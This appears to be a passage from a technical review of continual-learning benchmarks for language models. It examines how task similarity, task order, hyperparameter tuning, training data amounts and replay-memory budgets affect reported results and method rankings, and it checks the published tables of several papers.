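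Experiments from 2026 give mixed results on whether similarity between tasks helps. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) varied how many classes the last task, which followed four others, shared with the first. Forgetting of the first task rose as the overlap shrank. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) measured similarity as the angle between synthetic tasks that a model learns from examples in its input, without further training. Similar earlier tasks reduced error, while dissimilar ones interfered. But *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studied models that learn by trial and error, found no statistically significant effect of similarity by itself, because the effect depended on task complexity.

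None of these three experiments fine-tunes a language model on a sequence of text datasets. The closest language-model evidence comes from Zheng and colleagues, who made a model appear to forget facts about invented people. They conclude that such losses, which are recoverable, are likely when task types or formats are similar, and they recommend freezing the model's bottom layers in those cases. A sequence of similar tasks could therefore show a large drop in accuracy with little loss of knowledge.

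### Which methods a selection favours

Qiao and Mahdavi (2025) ran the same methods on three benchmarks with Llama-2-7B-chat in *Merge before Forget*. The third benchmark, SuperNI, mixes dialogue generation, information extraction, question answering, summarization and sentiment analysis. MagMax and KnOTS merge the adapters of successive tasks into one. MagMax keeps the largest change to each weight, while KnOTS first maps the adapters into a common space. SAPT-LoRA replays generated examples of earlier tasks.

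| Method | Standard benchmark | Fifteen datasets | SuperNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter, no protection | 76.0 | 68.7 | 22.6 |
| O-LoRA | 77.2 | 73.5 | 25.9 |
| MagMax | 80.3 | 73.4 | 11.2 |
| KnOTS | 68.2 | 59.9 | 32.4 |
| SAPT-LoRA | 81.1 | 81.9 | 50.9 |
| Multitask training | 80.9 | 78.1 | 45.2 |

MagMax beats KnOTS by 12 points on the standard benchmark but loses to it by 21 on SuperNI. Replay also looks much more valuable on SuperNI, where SAPT-LoRA leads the unprotected adapter by 28 points, compared with 5 on the standard benchmark. The unprotected adapter already reaches 94 per cent of the multitask score on the standard benchmark, which leaves little room for improvement, but it reaches only 50 per cent on SuperNI.

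Qiao and Mahdavi attribute MagMax's collapse to lower task similarity on SuperNI. That may be right, but SuperNI also requires longer answers, scores most of them by word overlap, and uses five training passes per task instead of one. Much of KnOTS's deficit on the first two benchmarks came from training each new adapter from scratch in this comparison. When Qiao and Mahdavi started each adapter from the previous task's adapter, KnOTS's scores rose to 80.1 and 73.8, about level with MagMax.

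Qiao and Mahdavi's results don't clearly show that the benefit of inheriting an adapter depends on how related the tasks are. They tested this on all three benchmarks with their own merging method, SLAO. The head start added 14.7 points on the standard benchmark, 15.2 on the fifteen datasets and 6.1 on SuperNI. But scores on SuperNI are lower overall, and the relative gains are similar, at 22, 26 and 20 per cent.

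*CL2GEC* (Qin, Ye and colleagues, 2025) is at the other extreme, with only one task. It trained models to correct grammatical errors in Chinese academic writing, one discipline at a time, across ten disciplines such as law, history and agriculture. Plain sequential fine-tuning caused almost no forgetting. In random discipline orders, backward transfer was −0.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B and −1.3 for Llama 3-8B, on a score that combines precision and recall.

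With so little forgetting to prevent, some standard methods had almost no effect. Replaying 5 per cent of the old data changed Qwen's final average from 29.6 to 29.9 and lowered Llama's from 22.5 to 20.8. Adding EWC to a LoRA adapter changed the average by less than 0.1 points for either model. Orthogonal gradient descent, which steers new updates away from directions that earlier tasks used, raised it by 3.0 points for Qwen and 1.8 for Llama. Qin and colleagues conclude that regularization methods beat replay and plain fine-tuning, but they built those methods on LoRA, and LoRA alone accounts for nearly all of EWC's advantage.

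Related tasks seem to favour methods that share parameters freely, and diverse tasks seem to favour replay. The evidence is thin because the benchmarks compared differ in much more than relatedness. A cleaner test would replace Amazon, IMDB and CB in the fifteen-dataset benchmark with datasets that test skills the other twelve don't. The replacements would match the originals in size, number of labels and the accuracy of a model trained on that dataset alone. If the ranking of methods changed, relatedness would be the most likely reason.

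## How task order changes results

Changing only the order of the tasks can change a model's average accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues trained BERT on the same five datasets in four random orders. With no protection against forgetting, its average accuracy ranged from 4.5 to 27.8 per cent. With replay it ranged from 44.6 to 67.2 per cent, and with their method, MbPA++, only from 70.2 to 70.9 per cent.

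MbPA++ stores past examples and replays a few of them during training. At test time, it also looks up the 32 stored examples most similar to the test item and briefly fine-tunes the model on them before answering. MbPA, an older method, does only the test-time lookup and fine-tuning. A-GEM uses stored examples to correct updates that would raise the error on those examples.

The averages below come from the paper's per-dataset scores.

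| Method | Yahoo last (i) | Yelp last (ii) | AG News last (iii) | DBpedia last (iv) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 14.8 | 22.0 | 21.3 | 4.4 | 17.5 |
| Replay | 67.1 | 64.7 | 54.7 | 44.6 | 22.6 |
| A-GEM | 70.7 | 65.9 | 67.5 | 63.6 | 7.0 |
| MbPA | 68.9 | 68.9 | 68.8 | 68.7 | 0.2 |
| MbPA++ | 70.8 | 70.9 | 70.2 | 70.7 | 0.7 |

The paper's summary differs from its per-dataset scores in three places. For unprotected training, it gives 27.8 when Yelp comes last, as noted earlier, and 26.7 when AG News comes last. For replay, it gives 64.7 when AG News comes last. The replay figure looks like a misprint, because the published replay mean of 57.8 fits 54.7, not 64.7. The published mean for unprotected training, 18.4, fits the summary's higher figures, while the per-dataset scores average 15.6.

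Task order hardly changes the results of MbPA and MbPA++, probably because both methods retrain the model just before every answer, mostly on examples from the same dataset as the test example. This makes the order of earlier training matter much less.

### What a forgetful model still gets right

The per-dataset scores for unprotected training show where its average comes from.

| Order | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
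|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i | Yelp 1.1 | AG News 0.0 | DBpedia 0.0 | Amazon 4.3 | Yahoo 68.7 |
| ii | DBpedia 0.0 | Yahoo 0.0 | AG News 3.1 | Amazon 57.9 | Yelp 48.9 |
| iii | Yelp 0.0 | Yahoo 0.0 | Amazon 1.3 | DBpedia 11.4 | AG News 93.9 |
| iv | AG News 0.0 | Yelp 0.0 | Amazon 0.0 | Yahoo 14.1 | DBpedia 8.1 |

In order i, Yahoo Answers supplies 93 per cent of the total. In order ii, Yelp and Amazon, which share their labels, supply 97 per cent, and in order iii AG News supplies 88 per cent. Order iv looks worse mainly because the model failed to learn DBpedia in the first place. If it had matched the multitask model's 95.9 on DBpedia, the average for order iv would have been 22.0.

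The score of a model that forgets earlier tasks depends largely on which dataset comes last. Suppose a model matches the multitask model on the last dataset, and on any other dataset with the same labels, but gets everything else wrong. Its average score would be 13.4 if the sequence ended with Yahoo Answers, 18.8 with AG News, 19.2 with DBpedia and 21.8 with Yelp or Amazon. These scores differ by up to about eight points, even though the model has forgotten as much as possible in every case.

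This effect is harder to see in longer sequences. The last of fifteen tasks can add at most 6.7 points to the average, compared with 20 for the last of five. On the fifteen-dataset benchmark, sequential fine-tuning of T5-large scored 7.4, 7.4 and 7.5 in the three orders that Wang and colleagues report. The scores barely differ because the model forgot nearly everything each time.

Order also matters when all tasks have the same answer format. On de Masson d'Autume and colleagues' question-answering sequence, training without any protection against forgetting averaged between 55.1 and 58.2 F1 in three orders but 41.6 in the fourth, the only one that ends with QuAC. QuAC's questions come from a dialogue and often make little sense alone ("what was the break?"). After training on them, the model scored 45.6 on SQuAD, compared with about 85 when SQuAD came last.

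### Rankings that depend on the order

Task order can change how methods rank because it affects some methods more than others. A-GEM is level with MbPA++ and 1.8 points ahead of MbPA when Yahoo Answers comes last, but trails them by 7.1 and 5.1 points when DBpedia comes last. A researcher who tested only the first order could reasonably conclude that retraining the model for every test item, as MbPA and MbPA++ do, makes it much slower to use and brings no benefit.

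A-GEM's results on question answering are even less stable. It beats unprotected training by 3.1 points on average, but the differences for the four task orders are −1.6, 3.3, 10.8 and −0.3. Almost all of the average lead comes from the order that ends with QuAC.

The same problem affects the comparison between O-LoRA and LFPT5, the best of the earlier methods in Wang and colleagues' table that don't need the task identity.

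| Benchmark and order | O-LoRA | LFPT5 | O-LoRA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four datasets, order 1 | 75.4 | 67.6 | 7.8 |
| Four datasets, order 2 | 75.7 | 72.6 | 3.1 |
| Four datasets, order 3 | 76.3 | 77.9 | −1.6 |
| Fifteen datasets, order 4 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 1.9 |
| Fifteen datasets, order 5 | 64.8 | 68.2 | −3.4 |
| Fifteen datasets, order 6 | 71.6 | 69.1 | 2.5 |

LFPT5 beats O-LoRA on order 3 of the four-dataset benchmark, although Wang and colleagues write that O-LoRA wins on every order. On the fifteen-dataset benchmark, O-LoRA beats LFPT5 on two orders and loses on one. Its mean lead there is 0.3 points when calculated from the individual scores, or 0.4 from the rounded averages.

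If we treat the three orders as a random sample, the 95 per cent interval for O-LoRA's lead over LFPT5 is about −8 to 8 points with fifteen datasets. With four datasets, the lead is 3.1 points and the interval is about −9 to 15. The orders aren't a random sample, and an interval from three numbers is crude, but neither result is good evidence that O-LoRA would beat LFPT5 in a new order.

Three task orders can be enough to detect a difference that is large and consistent. On fifteen datasets, O-LoRA scored 9.0, 6.3 and 9.9 points higher with its penalty on overlapping adapters than without it, and the same calculation gives an interval of about 4 to 13 points. The penalty seems to help on this benchmark, although Wang and colleagues chose its strength separately for each of these orders.

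### What the standard orders leave out

The four datasets have 24 possible orders. The benchmark uses three, all with Amazon second. This could easily be an accident, since three different orders drawn at random would keep at least one dataset in the same position about 16 per cent of the time. But it leaves untested what happens when Amazon comes first or last. Amazon is the only sentiment dataset of the four, so no sequence tests whether a model remembers all three topic datasets after learning to rate reviews.

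Fifteen datasets have about 1.3 trillion possible orders. Any three orders would cover little of that range, but these three are also unusually alike. Ten tasks appear in the same relative order in all three: MNLI, CB, COPA, QQP, RTE, IMDB, SST-2, DBpedia, AG News and Yahoo Answers. Independent shuffles would almost never produce this. Order 6 is order 5 with Yelp and Amazon moved from near the end to the start, and MultiRC, BoolQ and WiC moved from the start to the end.

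Of the 105 pairs of tasks, 48 keep the same order in all three sequences, compared with about 26 expected from random shuffles. These 48 include most of the pairs of related tasks. MNLI always comes before CB, and CB before RTE. DBpedia comes before AG News, and AG News before Yahoo Answers. IMDB comes before SST-2, and Yelp before Amazon.

The benchmark's three task orders limit what it can show about related tasks. In every order, a related task follows MNLI, CB, DBpedia and AG News and can restore what the model lost, but none follows RTE or Yahoo Answers. CB, which has very little training data, always comes straight after MNLI, which teaches nearly the same skill. A method that transfers well from a large dataset to a small one therefore benefits in all three orders, so averaging over them can't remove that advantage.

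Eight of the ten sequential methods in Wang and colleagues' table also have their lowest score on Order 5. The paper gives no per-dataset scores, so it's impossible to tell whether the cause is that MultiRC, BoolQ and WiC come early, that the review datasets come late, or something else.

### Running every order

Five tasks are few enough to test in every order. Hussain and colleagues trained BERT on all 120 orders of BoolQ, WiC, Yelp, a part-of-speech tagging dataset and FewRel, a dataset about relations between named things. They chose the order with the lowest final accuracy, 62.9 per cent, as their main benchmark. That order was BoolQ, part-of-speech tagging, WiC, FewRel, Yelp. It also had the most forgetting, 16.8 points, and the lowest accuracy averaged over training.

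Five later runs on this order, each with a different random seed, averaged 68.3 for final accuracy and 12.8 for forgetting. At least part of the order's apparent difficulty was therefore probably bad luck in the first run. The five runs had a spread of 3.9 points. If all 120 orders were equally hard and single runs varied by that much, the worst result would still be about 10 points below the average. Anyone searching for the hardest order should use one set of runs to choose it and a new set to score it.

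Testing on a hard order helps find a method's weaknesses, but it doesn't show how the method does in general. Hussain and colleagues partly dealt with this by adding typical orders. For each of forgetting, final accuracy and accuracy over the course of training, they picked an order whose score fell in the most common range among the 120 orders. A benchmark could use a typical order to compare methods and a hard one to test their limits.

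Their search can't separate the effect of task order from random variation between training runs, because that requires repeated runs of every order. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in another field, motion forecasting for self-driving vehicles, in *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?* Their models predict where a road user will end up, and the four tasks are urban merges, highway merges, intersections and roundabouts. They trained four algorithms in all 24 orders, three times each, for 288 runs in all.

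The table shows how much each source contributed to the variation in prediction error, measured just after the model learned each task.

| Runs included | Order, % | Algorithm, % | Algorithms reacting differently to order, % | Training luck, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 orders | 71.3 | 1.3 | 11.3 | 16.0 |
| The 18 orders that don't start with urban merges | 30.6 | 2.3 | 16.3 | 50.8 |
| All 24 orders, leaving out the error on the first task | 25.6 | 2.3 | 20.2 | 52.0 |

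The 71 per cent is weaker evidence that order matters than it looks, because nearly all of it comes from sequences that began with urban merges. That task has 5,378 training records, while the others have 10 to 25 times as many. When it came first, the untrained model couldn't learn it, and the average error was 21.5 metres, compared with 1.0 to 2.8 metres for the other starting tasks. By the end of training, the error on urban merges was about 1 metre wherever it had come in the sequence.

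This bad start also distorts backward transfer. Li and colleagues average it over the stages of training, so the first task has all the weight at the second stage, half at the third and a third at the fourth, which adds up to 11/18 of the total. In orders that start with urban merges, the average backward transfer is an improvement of 12.2 metres, but most of this is recovery from the failed start. The final error in these orders was 1.28 metres, only slightly lower than the figure of about 1.5 metres in the others.

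Some apparent order effects were due to chance. The four algorithms' rankings were exactly reversed between two orders that start with urban merges and highway merges and differ only in their last two tasks, even with three runs of each order. But the rankings mostly reflected error on the first task, before the two orders diverged. Each algorithm had the lowest error just after learning in at least three of the 24 orders, but the best algorithm was clearly ahead of the runner-up in only four.

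The final error gave a more reliable ranking. SyReM had the lowest average, 1.08 metres against 1.43 for the next best, and a clear lead in 17 of the 24 orders. Task order strongly affected the scores, but the winner was still fairly stable on the measure that most users would care about.

A small first dataset probably does less damage on the text benchmarks than it would with a model trained from scratch, because the language model is already pretrained. The standard orders can't be used to test this, since the fifteen-task sequences start with MNLI, MultiRC or Yelp, and never with CB or COPA, the two smallest datasets.

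### Similar or dissimilar neighbours

According to *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025), Bell and Lawrence (2022) found in their experiments that learning goes better when consecutive tasks are dissimilar, though they had expected the opposite. Li and Hiratani (2025) reached a similar conclusion and also recommended ordering tasks from least to most typical.

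Tsipory and colleagues explain why dissimilar neighbours might help, using linear regression tasks that one set of weights, w\*, can solve together. Each task has many solutions, which form a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat surface, and all these surfaces meet at w\*. Training on a task until the error reaches zero moves the weights to the nearest point on that task's surface. By Pythagoras' theorem, the distance to w\* then changes as follows:

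(new distance to w\*)² = (old distance to w\*)² − (length of the step)²

The further training on a task moves the model's weights, the closer the model gets to solving all the tasks. In a "greedy" ordering, the next task is therefore always the one that will move the weights furthest, or the one on which the model currently has the largest error.

For example, suppose the solutions to four tasks are lines through w\* at angles of 0, 20, 40 and 60 degrees. Each step from one line to another multiplies the distance to w\* by the cosine of the angle between them. The model starts on the line for its first task, at distance 1 from w\*. If it learns the tasks in order of angle, it makes three 20-degree steps and ends at distance 0.83. If it learns them in the order 20, 60, 0, 40, its steps are 40, 60 and 40 degrees, and it ends at distance 0.29. The average squared distance from the four lines,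 which measures the remaining error on the tasks, is 0.22 in the first case and 0.014 in the second.

In experiments by Tsipory and colleagues, greedy orders reduced the average error faster than random ones, both on synthetic regression tasks and on image classification with a fixed pretrained network and a trainable linear output layer. With random orders, the average error after k tasks is at most proportional to 1/√k. Greedy orders that visit each task once have no such guarantee, and the researchers construct collections of tasks on which these orders leave a substantial error however many tasks there are. If the learner may repeat tasks, the greedy error is at most proportional to 1/∛k. They also propose mixing greedy and random choices, which keeps the guarantee of random orders.

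Two experiments with language models suggest instead that it is better to place similar tasks next to each other. In *The Parts Are Greater Than the Sum*, Tang, Yuen and colleagues (2026) split the eight tasks of the TRACE benchmark into two groups of four and trained a separate adapter on each group. Their program ordered the tasks within each group to avoid abrupt changes from one to the next, measuring similarity by the tasks' gradients and by features such as answer length.

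| Order | Average score, group 1 | Average score, group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order 1 | 54.86 | 25.89 |
| Random order 2 | 54.02 | 27.75 |
| Chosen order | 55.81 | 33.90 |

The gain of 6 to 8 points in the second group is large, but the comparison uses only two random orders out of 24. The program is also designed to put complex tasks early and avoid a disruptive last task, so the gain can't be attributed to similarity alone. Compared with the second random order, the program's order reduced forgetting on a set of arithmetic problems from 23 points to zero but increased it on meeting summaries from 5 points to 17.

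Qin and colleagues compared one task order for Chinese grammar correction, based on similarity between academic disciplines, with the average of five random orders. Across seven training methods and two models, the similarity-based order gave a higher final average in 12 of the 14 cases, usually by 1 to 2 points. Backward transfer improved for all seven methods on Llama 3-8B but worsened for four of the seven on Qwen2.5-7B.

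These 14 cases are much weaker evidence than they seem, because they all use the same similarity-based order. Qin and colleagues don't report how much results varied across the random orders, so the similarity-based order may just be a fairly lucky one. The choice of order did affect how the methods compared. On Llama, orthogonal gradient descent led the next best method by 1.8 points in the random orders but was level with EWC in the similarity-based order.

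The theory and these experiments don't directly contradict each other, because the theory assumes that one set of weights solves every task perfectly and that training continues until the error on each task is zero. Neither assumption is likely to hold when a language model trains for a few passes on summaries and arithmetic. In the fifteen-dataset benchmark, all three orders place several of the same related datasets next to each other, such as Yelp and Amazon. This matters more than the direction of the effect, because if similar neighbours help or hurt some methods more than others, every run contains the same bias.

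### Order as a source of variance

A score varies for two reasons: the order, and the random choices made within a training run. Li and colleagues write this as the law of total variance:

Var(score) = average variance between runs of the same order + variance between the orders' expected scores

Repeating one task order with new random seeds measures only the variation between seeds. The resulting error bar can be very small even when another order would give a quite different score.

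For a fixed number of runs, testing more task orders gives a more precise mean than repeating each order with more seeds. If a team tests K random orders with S seeds each, the variance of the overall mean is σₒ²/K + σᵣ²/(KS), where σₒ is the standard deviation between orders and σᵣ is the standard deviation between runs of the same order. Adding seeds reduces only the second term. With σₒ = 3 and σᵣ = 1, nine runs give a standard error of 1.8 points when split into three orders with three seeds each, and 1.1 points when each run uses a different order. A few repeated runs are still useful for estimating σᵣ.

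When two methods are tested on the same task orders, the useful comparison is the difference between their scores on each order, because any difficulty they share cancels out. O-LoRA's lead over LFPT5 on fifteen datasets has a standard deviation of 3.2 points across orders. With that much variation, establishing a 1-point lead would take about 40 orders.

Readers can do a rough version of Li and colleagues' breakdown using published tables. These tables rarely include repeated runs of the same task order, so the last column combines random variation between training runs with differences in how order affects each method.

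| Scores compared | Method, % | Order, % | Everything else, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Masson d'Autume and colleagues: replay, A-GEM, MbPA and MbPA++ on five datasets | 53 | 17 | 30 |
| Wang and colleagues: six methods with protection against forgetting on fifteen datasets | 96 | 2 | 2 |
| Wang and colleagues: O-LoRA and LFPT5 on fifteen datasets | Below 1 | 71 | 29 |

The last two rows use the same benchmark and the same three orders. Order hardly matters across six methods whose averages range from 45 to 70, but it matters far more than the choice of method when only the best two are compared. A percentage of this kind is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the methods it covers. Testing three orders may be enough to reject a poor method, but not to rank two good ones.

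A better choice of orders costs little on the four-dataset benchmark. These four sequences put each dataset in each position once, and each dataset directly follows every other dataset once:

| First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Amazon | Yahoo | DBpedia |
| Amazon | DBpedia | AG News | Yahoo |
| DBpedia | Yahoo | Amazon | AG News |
| Yahoo | AG News | DBpedia | Amazon |

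This takes one more order than the current practice and no longer keeps Amazon in the same position. With fifteen datasets, putting each one in every position equally often would take at least fifteen orders. An option that needs less compute is to draw new random orders, making sure that the first and last tasks vary, and to run every method on the same orders.

Li and colleagues recommend that papers state how they chose their orders and report the result for each one, grouped by starting task. They also recommend reporting the final error and the error just after learning, the latter both with and without the first task. If a paper gives some orders more weight than others, its authors should fix the weights before seeing the results. For the text benchmarks, it would also be useful to report per-dataset scores for every order, which fit in one appendix table. In de Masson d'Autume and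 colleagues' paper, readers can tell that three of the published averages don't match only because the paper includes these scores.

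## Training data, tuning and memory budgets

The amount of training data can double one method's lead over another. Razdaibiedina and colleagues ran the fifteen-dataset sequence with 20, 200 and 1,000 training examples per class. The scores for T5-large are averages over three task orders.

| Method | 20 per class | 200 per class | 1,000 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 9.7 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
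| Replay | 43.6 | 44.2 | 54.4 |
| LFPT5 | 54.3 | 58.2 | 69.2 |
| Progressive Prompts | 76.2 | 78.7 | 79.5 |
| Separate prompt per task | 69.8 | 75.2 | 77.0 |
| Per-task fine-tuning | 68.2 | 73.7 | 78.1 |

Progressive Prompts leads LFPT5 by 22 points with 20 examples per class, but by only 10 with 1,000. When the gap between two methods is smaller, the amount of training data can change which one scores higher. Separate prompts beat per-task fine-tuning by 1.6 points with 20 examples per class but lose by 1.1 with 1,000. On BERT the order reverses, and separate prompts lose by 2.6 points with 20 examples but win by 4.1 with 1,000.

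Sequential fine-tuning is the only method in the table that gets worse with more data, probably because more data means more updates on each later task, which can overwrite what the model learned from earlier ones.

The replay scores are harder to interpret because the memory grows with the training set. Razdaibiedina and colleagues stored 1 per cent of each class, with a minimum of one example, so the three settings store 1, 2 and 10 examples per class. T5's replay score hardly changes between the first two settings, then rises by 10 points in the third. That rise could come from five times as much training data or five times as much memory.

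The 20-example setting also uses 520 labelled examples per class, counting the 500 validation examples per class mentioned in the paper's main text. Someone with that many would normally train on most of them.

### Passes and updates

Papers that use the same examples may train on them for very different lengths of time. For T5, Razdaibiedina and colleagues trained prompts for up to 300 passes with 20 examples per class, 150 passes with 200 examples, and 10 passes with 1,000. At their batch size of 8, a two-class task gets at most 1,500, 7,500 and 2,500 updates in these three settings. The middle setting therefore allows three times as many updates as the largest, so differences between the settings in the table reflect the amount of training as well as the amount of data.

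Wang and colleagues trained O-LoRA for one pass with a batch size of 64. If each task had 1,000 examples, as they state, that is 16 updates per task. When a method trained for 16 updates scores lower than one trained for up to 2,500, the difference is weak evidence about how well either resists forgetting.

More passes over the training data don't help every method. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's network with no protection against forgetting did worse with five passes than with one. But a single pass can leave a task unlearned, even with plenty of data. When de Masson d'Autume and colleagues trained BERT on DBpedia alone, it scored 30.5 per cent, compared with 95.9 for their multitask model. That low score brought the average of their five single-dataset models down to 60.7. The researchers took MbPA++'s average of 70.6 as a sign of positive transfer between tasks, but the single-dataset models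 would have averaged 73.8 if the DBpedia model had scored 95.9.

### Choosing settings without seeing later tasks

Most methods have settings to choose, such as the learning rate or the strength of a penalty. In ordinary machine learning, researchers try several values and keep the one with the best validation score. In continual learning, the score of interest is the average across tasks after training on the last one, which isn't available during the first task. Choosing settings by that average means running the whole sequence several times, with data that the learner isn't supposed to have yet.

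*Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning* (Lee, Hellan and colleagues, 2024) compares five ways of choosing hyperparameters. The last column shows how many times a model must train on a task if there are fifteen tasks and ten candidate settings.

| Protocol | Validation data used to choose | Training runs on single tasks |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | All tasks, after the full sequence | 165 |
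| First task | First task only, then settings stay fixed | 25 |
| Current task | Current task | 165 |
| Seen tasks, from stored validation sets | Current and all earlier tasks | 150 |
| Seen tasks, from the replay memory | Current task and a sample of stored examples | 165 |

In tests with five replay methods on image datasets, no protocol was consistently best. On average, tuning on the first task gave scores 0.4 to 0.9 points lower than tuning on the final result. Those averages may be slightly off, because the results for one method, iCaRL, are identical on two datasets, which looks like a copying error.

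The ranking of methods can change even when the average difference is small. On CORe50, an object-recognition dataset, the replay method DER++ beat another, ESMER, by 51.9 to 45.1 when Lee and colleagues chose settings by the final result. When they chose settings on the first task, ESMER won by 47.1 to 46.1. DER++ had 90 candidate settings and ESMER had 30, so DER++ may have had more to gain from a search that used results from the whole task sequence.

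Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, tested whether good hyperparameter settings carry over to new data. They tuned image-classification methods on one set of 100 ImageNet classes, trying 30 random settings per method, then ran the best settings on 100 different classes. Newer methods generally did better on the first set, as their papers had reported, but on the second set two of the newest, FOSTER and MEMO, fell behind older methods such as WA and PODNet. A poor search is an unlikely explanation, since the chosen settings had mostly matched or beaten the published ones on the first set. Across about 8,000 runs, most of the recent methods failed to reproduce their reported performance.

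Cha and Cho also found that many image papers tune directly on test data, which can greatly inflate scores. If ten settings are equally good and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, the highest of the ten scores will on average be about 3.5 points above the true mean.

### How the text papers tuned

De Masson d'Autume and colleagues tuned only the learning rate that MbPA++ uses for test-time fine-tuning. They tried two values on the first task order and used the better one on the other three. This still requires a full run before the real one, but tuning on the first order doesn't seem to have raised its score much, since MbPA++ scored almost the same on all four.

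Huang and colleagues chose IDBR's penalty strengths from a few candidates on their reduced datasets, and reused them on the full ones.

O-LoRA allows far more tuning. Wang and colleagues used a penalty strength of 0.5 throughout the four-dataset benchmark, but for the fifteen-dataset benchmark their appendix lists two strengths for each task in each task order, 90 numbers in all. One is the weight of the penalty on overlapping adapters, and the other doesn't appear in the paper's training objective. The overlap penalty for MNLI is 0.5 in one order and 0.02 in another, and for DBpedia it is 5 in one and 0.5 in another.

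Wang and colleagues don't explain how they chose these numbers. If they used the final average, the search used information that no learner would have partway through a sequence. O-LoRA leads LFPT5 by an average of only 0.3 or 0.4 points on this benchmark. Lee and colleagues found a larger average difference between tuning on the first task and tuning on the final result in the same kind of split-task benchmark. The fairest check would be to rerun O-LoRA with one fixed strength on all three orders.

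Poor tuning can also make an older method look weak. In *Efficient Meta Lifelong-Learning with Limited Memory*, Wang, Mehta and colleagues (2020) rebuilt MbPA++ with a test-time learning rate at least 20 times smaller than either of the original candidate values. Its score on the five datasets rose from 70.6 to 75.3. Tuning wasn't the only cause, because scores also rose for training without protection against forgetting (from 18.4 to 37.8) and for plain replay (from 57.8 to 69.1). Their own method, Meta-MbPA, scored 77.3, which is 6.7 points above the published MbPA++ but only 2.0 above the rebuilt one.

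Plain replay may need only a small memory. In *How Relevant is Selective Memory Population in Lifelong Language Learning?*, it averaged 71.0 on the same four orders with a 10 per cent memory, slightly more than the original MbPA++ averaged with a full memory.

### Early stopping on old tasks

Early stopping means testing the model on validation data during training and keeping the version with the best score. In continual learning, the result depends on which tasks supply the validation data. Suppose a model is learning its fifth task, with these invented accuracies:

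| After pass | Fifth task | Mean of the four earlier tasks | Mean of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 70 | 68 |
| 2 | 75 | 50 | 55 |
| 3 | 80 | 30 | 40 |

With the same training method, a researcher who checks only the current task keeps the model from the third pass, with an average of 40, while one who checks all tasks seen so far keeps the model from the first pass, with an average of 68.

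In their main text, Razdaibiedina and colleagues describe checking all tasks seen so far, following Huang and colleagues, but in their appendix they describe checking only the current one. This ambiguity affects the baselines more than the proposed method, Progressive Prompts. The two rules give the same result for Progressive Prompts, because later training can't change the frozen prompts that earlier tasks use, but they could give quite different results for sequential fine-tuning and replay.

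Checking performance on old tasks also requires keeping labelled data from them. In Huang and colleagues' reduced setting, the validation sets are as large as the training sets, while IDBR's replay memory holds 1 per cent of the training examples. When the model learns DBpedia last, its memory holds about 480 old examples, but the researchers evaluate it on 48,000 other old examples. A method that stores no old training data still depends on old data if it uses old validation data to decide when to stop training.

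### What "1 per cent" means

MbPA++ stores every training example by default and scores 70.6. Storing half of them lowers the score to 70.3, and storing a tenth, which is still 57,500 examples, lowers it to 67.6. Other papers report memories or replay rates of 1 per cent, but this figure can refer either to the share of examples a method stores or to how often it replays them.

| Method | Share of training examples stored | Old examples replayed per 100 new ones |
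|---|---|---|
| Replay and MbPA++, original version | 100% | 1 |
| Meta-MbPA | 1% | 1 |
| IDBR | 1% | 10 for each earlier task |
| Replay in Razdaibiedina and colleagues | 1% of each class, at least one example | Not stated |

While learning the fifth task, IDBR replays 40 old examples for every 100 new ones. On each pass over a new task, it sees each stored example about ten times. The original replay model stores 100 times as many examples as IDBR, up to 575,000, but replays far fewer. It draws about 5,700, so it never revisits most of what it stores.

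If a method stores enough data, its continual training may add little. Wang, Mehta and colleagues checked this by training a multitask model on only as many examples as the memory would hold.

| Memory | Multitask training on that much data | MbPA++, rebuilt | Meta-MbPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.4 | 73.1 | 77.3 |
| 10% | 70.5 | 73.5 | 78.0 |

With a 10 per cent memory, MbPA++ scores only 3 points higher than a model trained on just 10 per cent of the data. The gap is much larger at 1 per cent, which may be partly because the model trained on the smaller sample had so little training. One pass over 5,750 examples with a batch size of 32 is only 180 updates, and more passes might raise that model's score of 50.4 considerably.

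Which examples a method stores can matter more than how many. In *How Relevant is Selective Memory Population in Lifelong Language Learning?*, a 10 per cent memory gave an average of 71.0 when every example seen so far had an equal chance of being in it. Storing the examples that most surprised the model gave 60.9, probably because the memory filled up with examples from recent tasks. Most selection rules gained little from a larger memory, and at 50 to 70 per cent all the rules performed similarly.

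### Computation during training and testing

MbPA++ takes about as long to train as an unprotected model, but it is much slower to test. It makes 30 updates for each of the 38,000 test items, or 1.14 million in total, while training takes about 18,000 updates with the same batch size. Wang, Mehta and colleagues found that testing took 66.6 hours on one graphics processor.

De Masson d'Autume and colleagues raised accuracy from 68.4 to 71.6 by retrieving 128 stored examples per test item instead of 8. A comparison that counts only training time leaves out the extra computation this requires at test time.

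Meta-MbPA cut testing to 2.9 hours by making the 30 updates once for the whole test set, using random examples from memory. Since these updates no longer depend on the test item, they amount to a final round of replay. Other replay methods could add the same round with almost no extra computation, and a fair comparison would include it for them too.

Simple methods may do best when computation is limited. *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (2023) capped the computation at each time step and found that simple replay beat every specialised method it tested, across several budgets. Those experiments used images. A similar test on the fifteen text datasets would be useful because methods such as LFPT5 use extra computation to generate examples from earlier tasks.

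### Comparing replay with replay-free methods

Wang and colleagues argue that replay requires more computation as tasks accumulate, while O-LoRA adds none to training. The first claim is true if a method replays a fixed number of examples per old task, as IDBR does, but not if the total number is fixed. O-LoRA's penalty also takes more computation as tasks accumulate, because it compares the new adapter with every earlier one, although this calculation is small.

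Replay-free methods don't necessarily store less than replay methods. The sizes below are rough estimates for T5-large after fifteen tasks, assuming four bytes per number and 1,000 characters per text.

| Method | What it keeps | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Replay, 10 examples per class | 600 texts | 0.6 MB |
| Progressive Prompts, 10 tokens per task | 150 prompt vectors | 0.6 MB |
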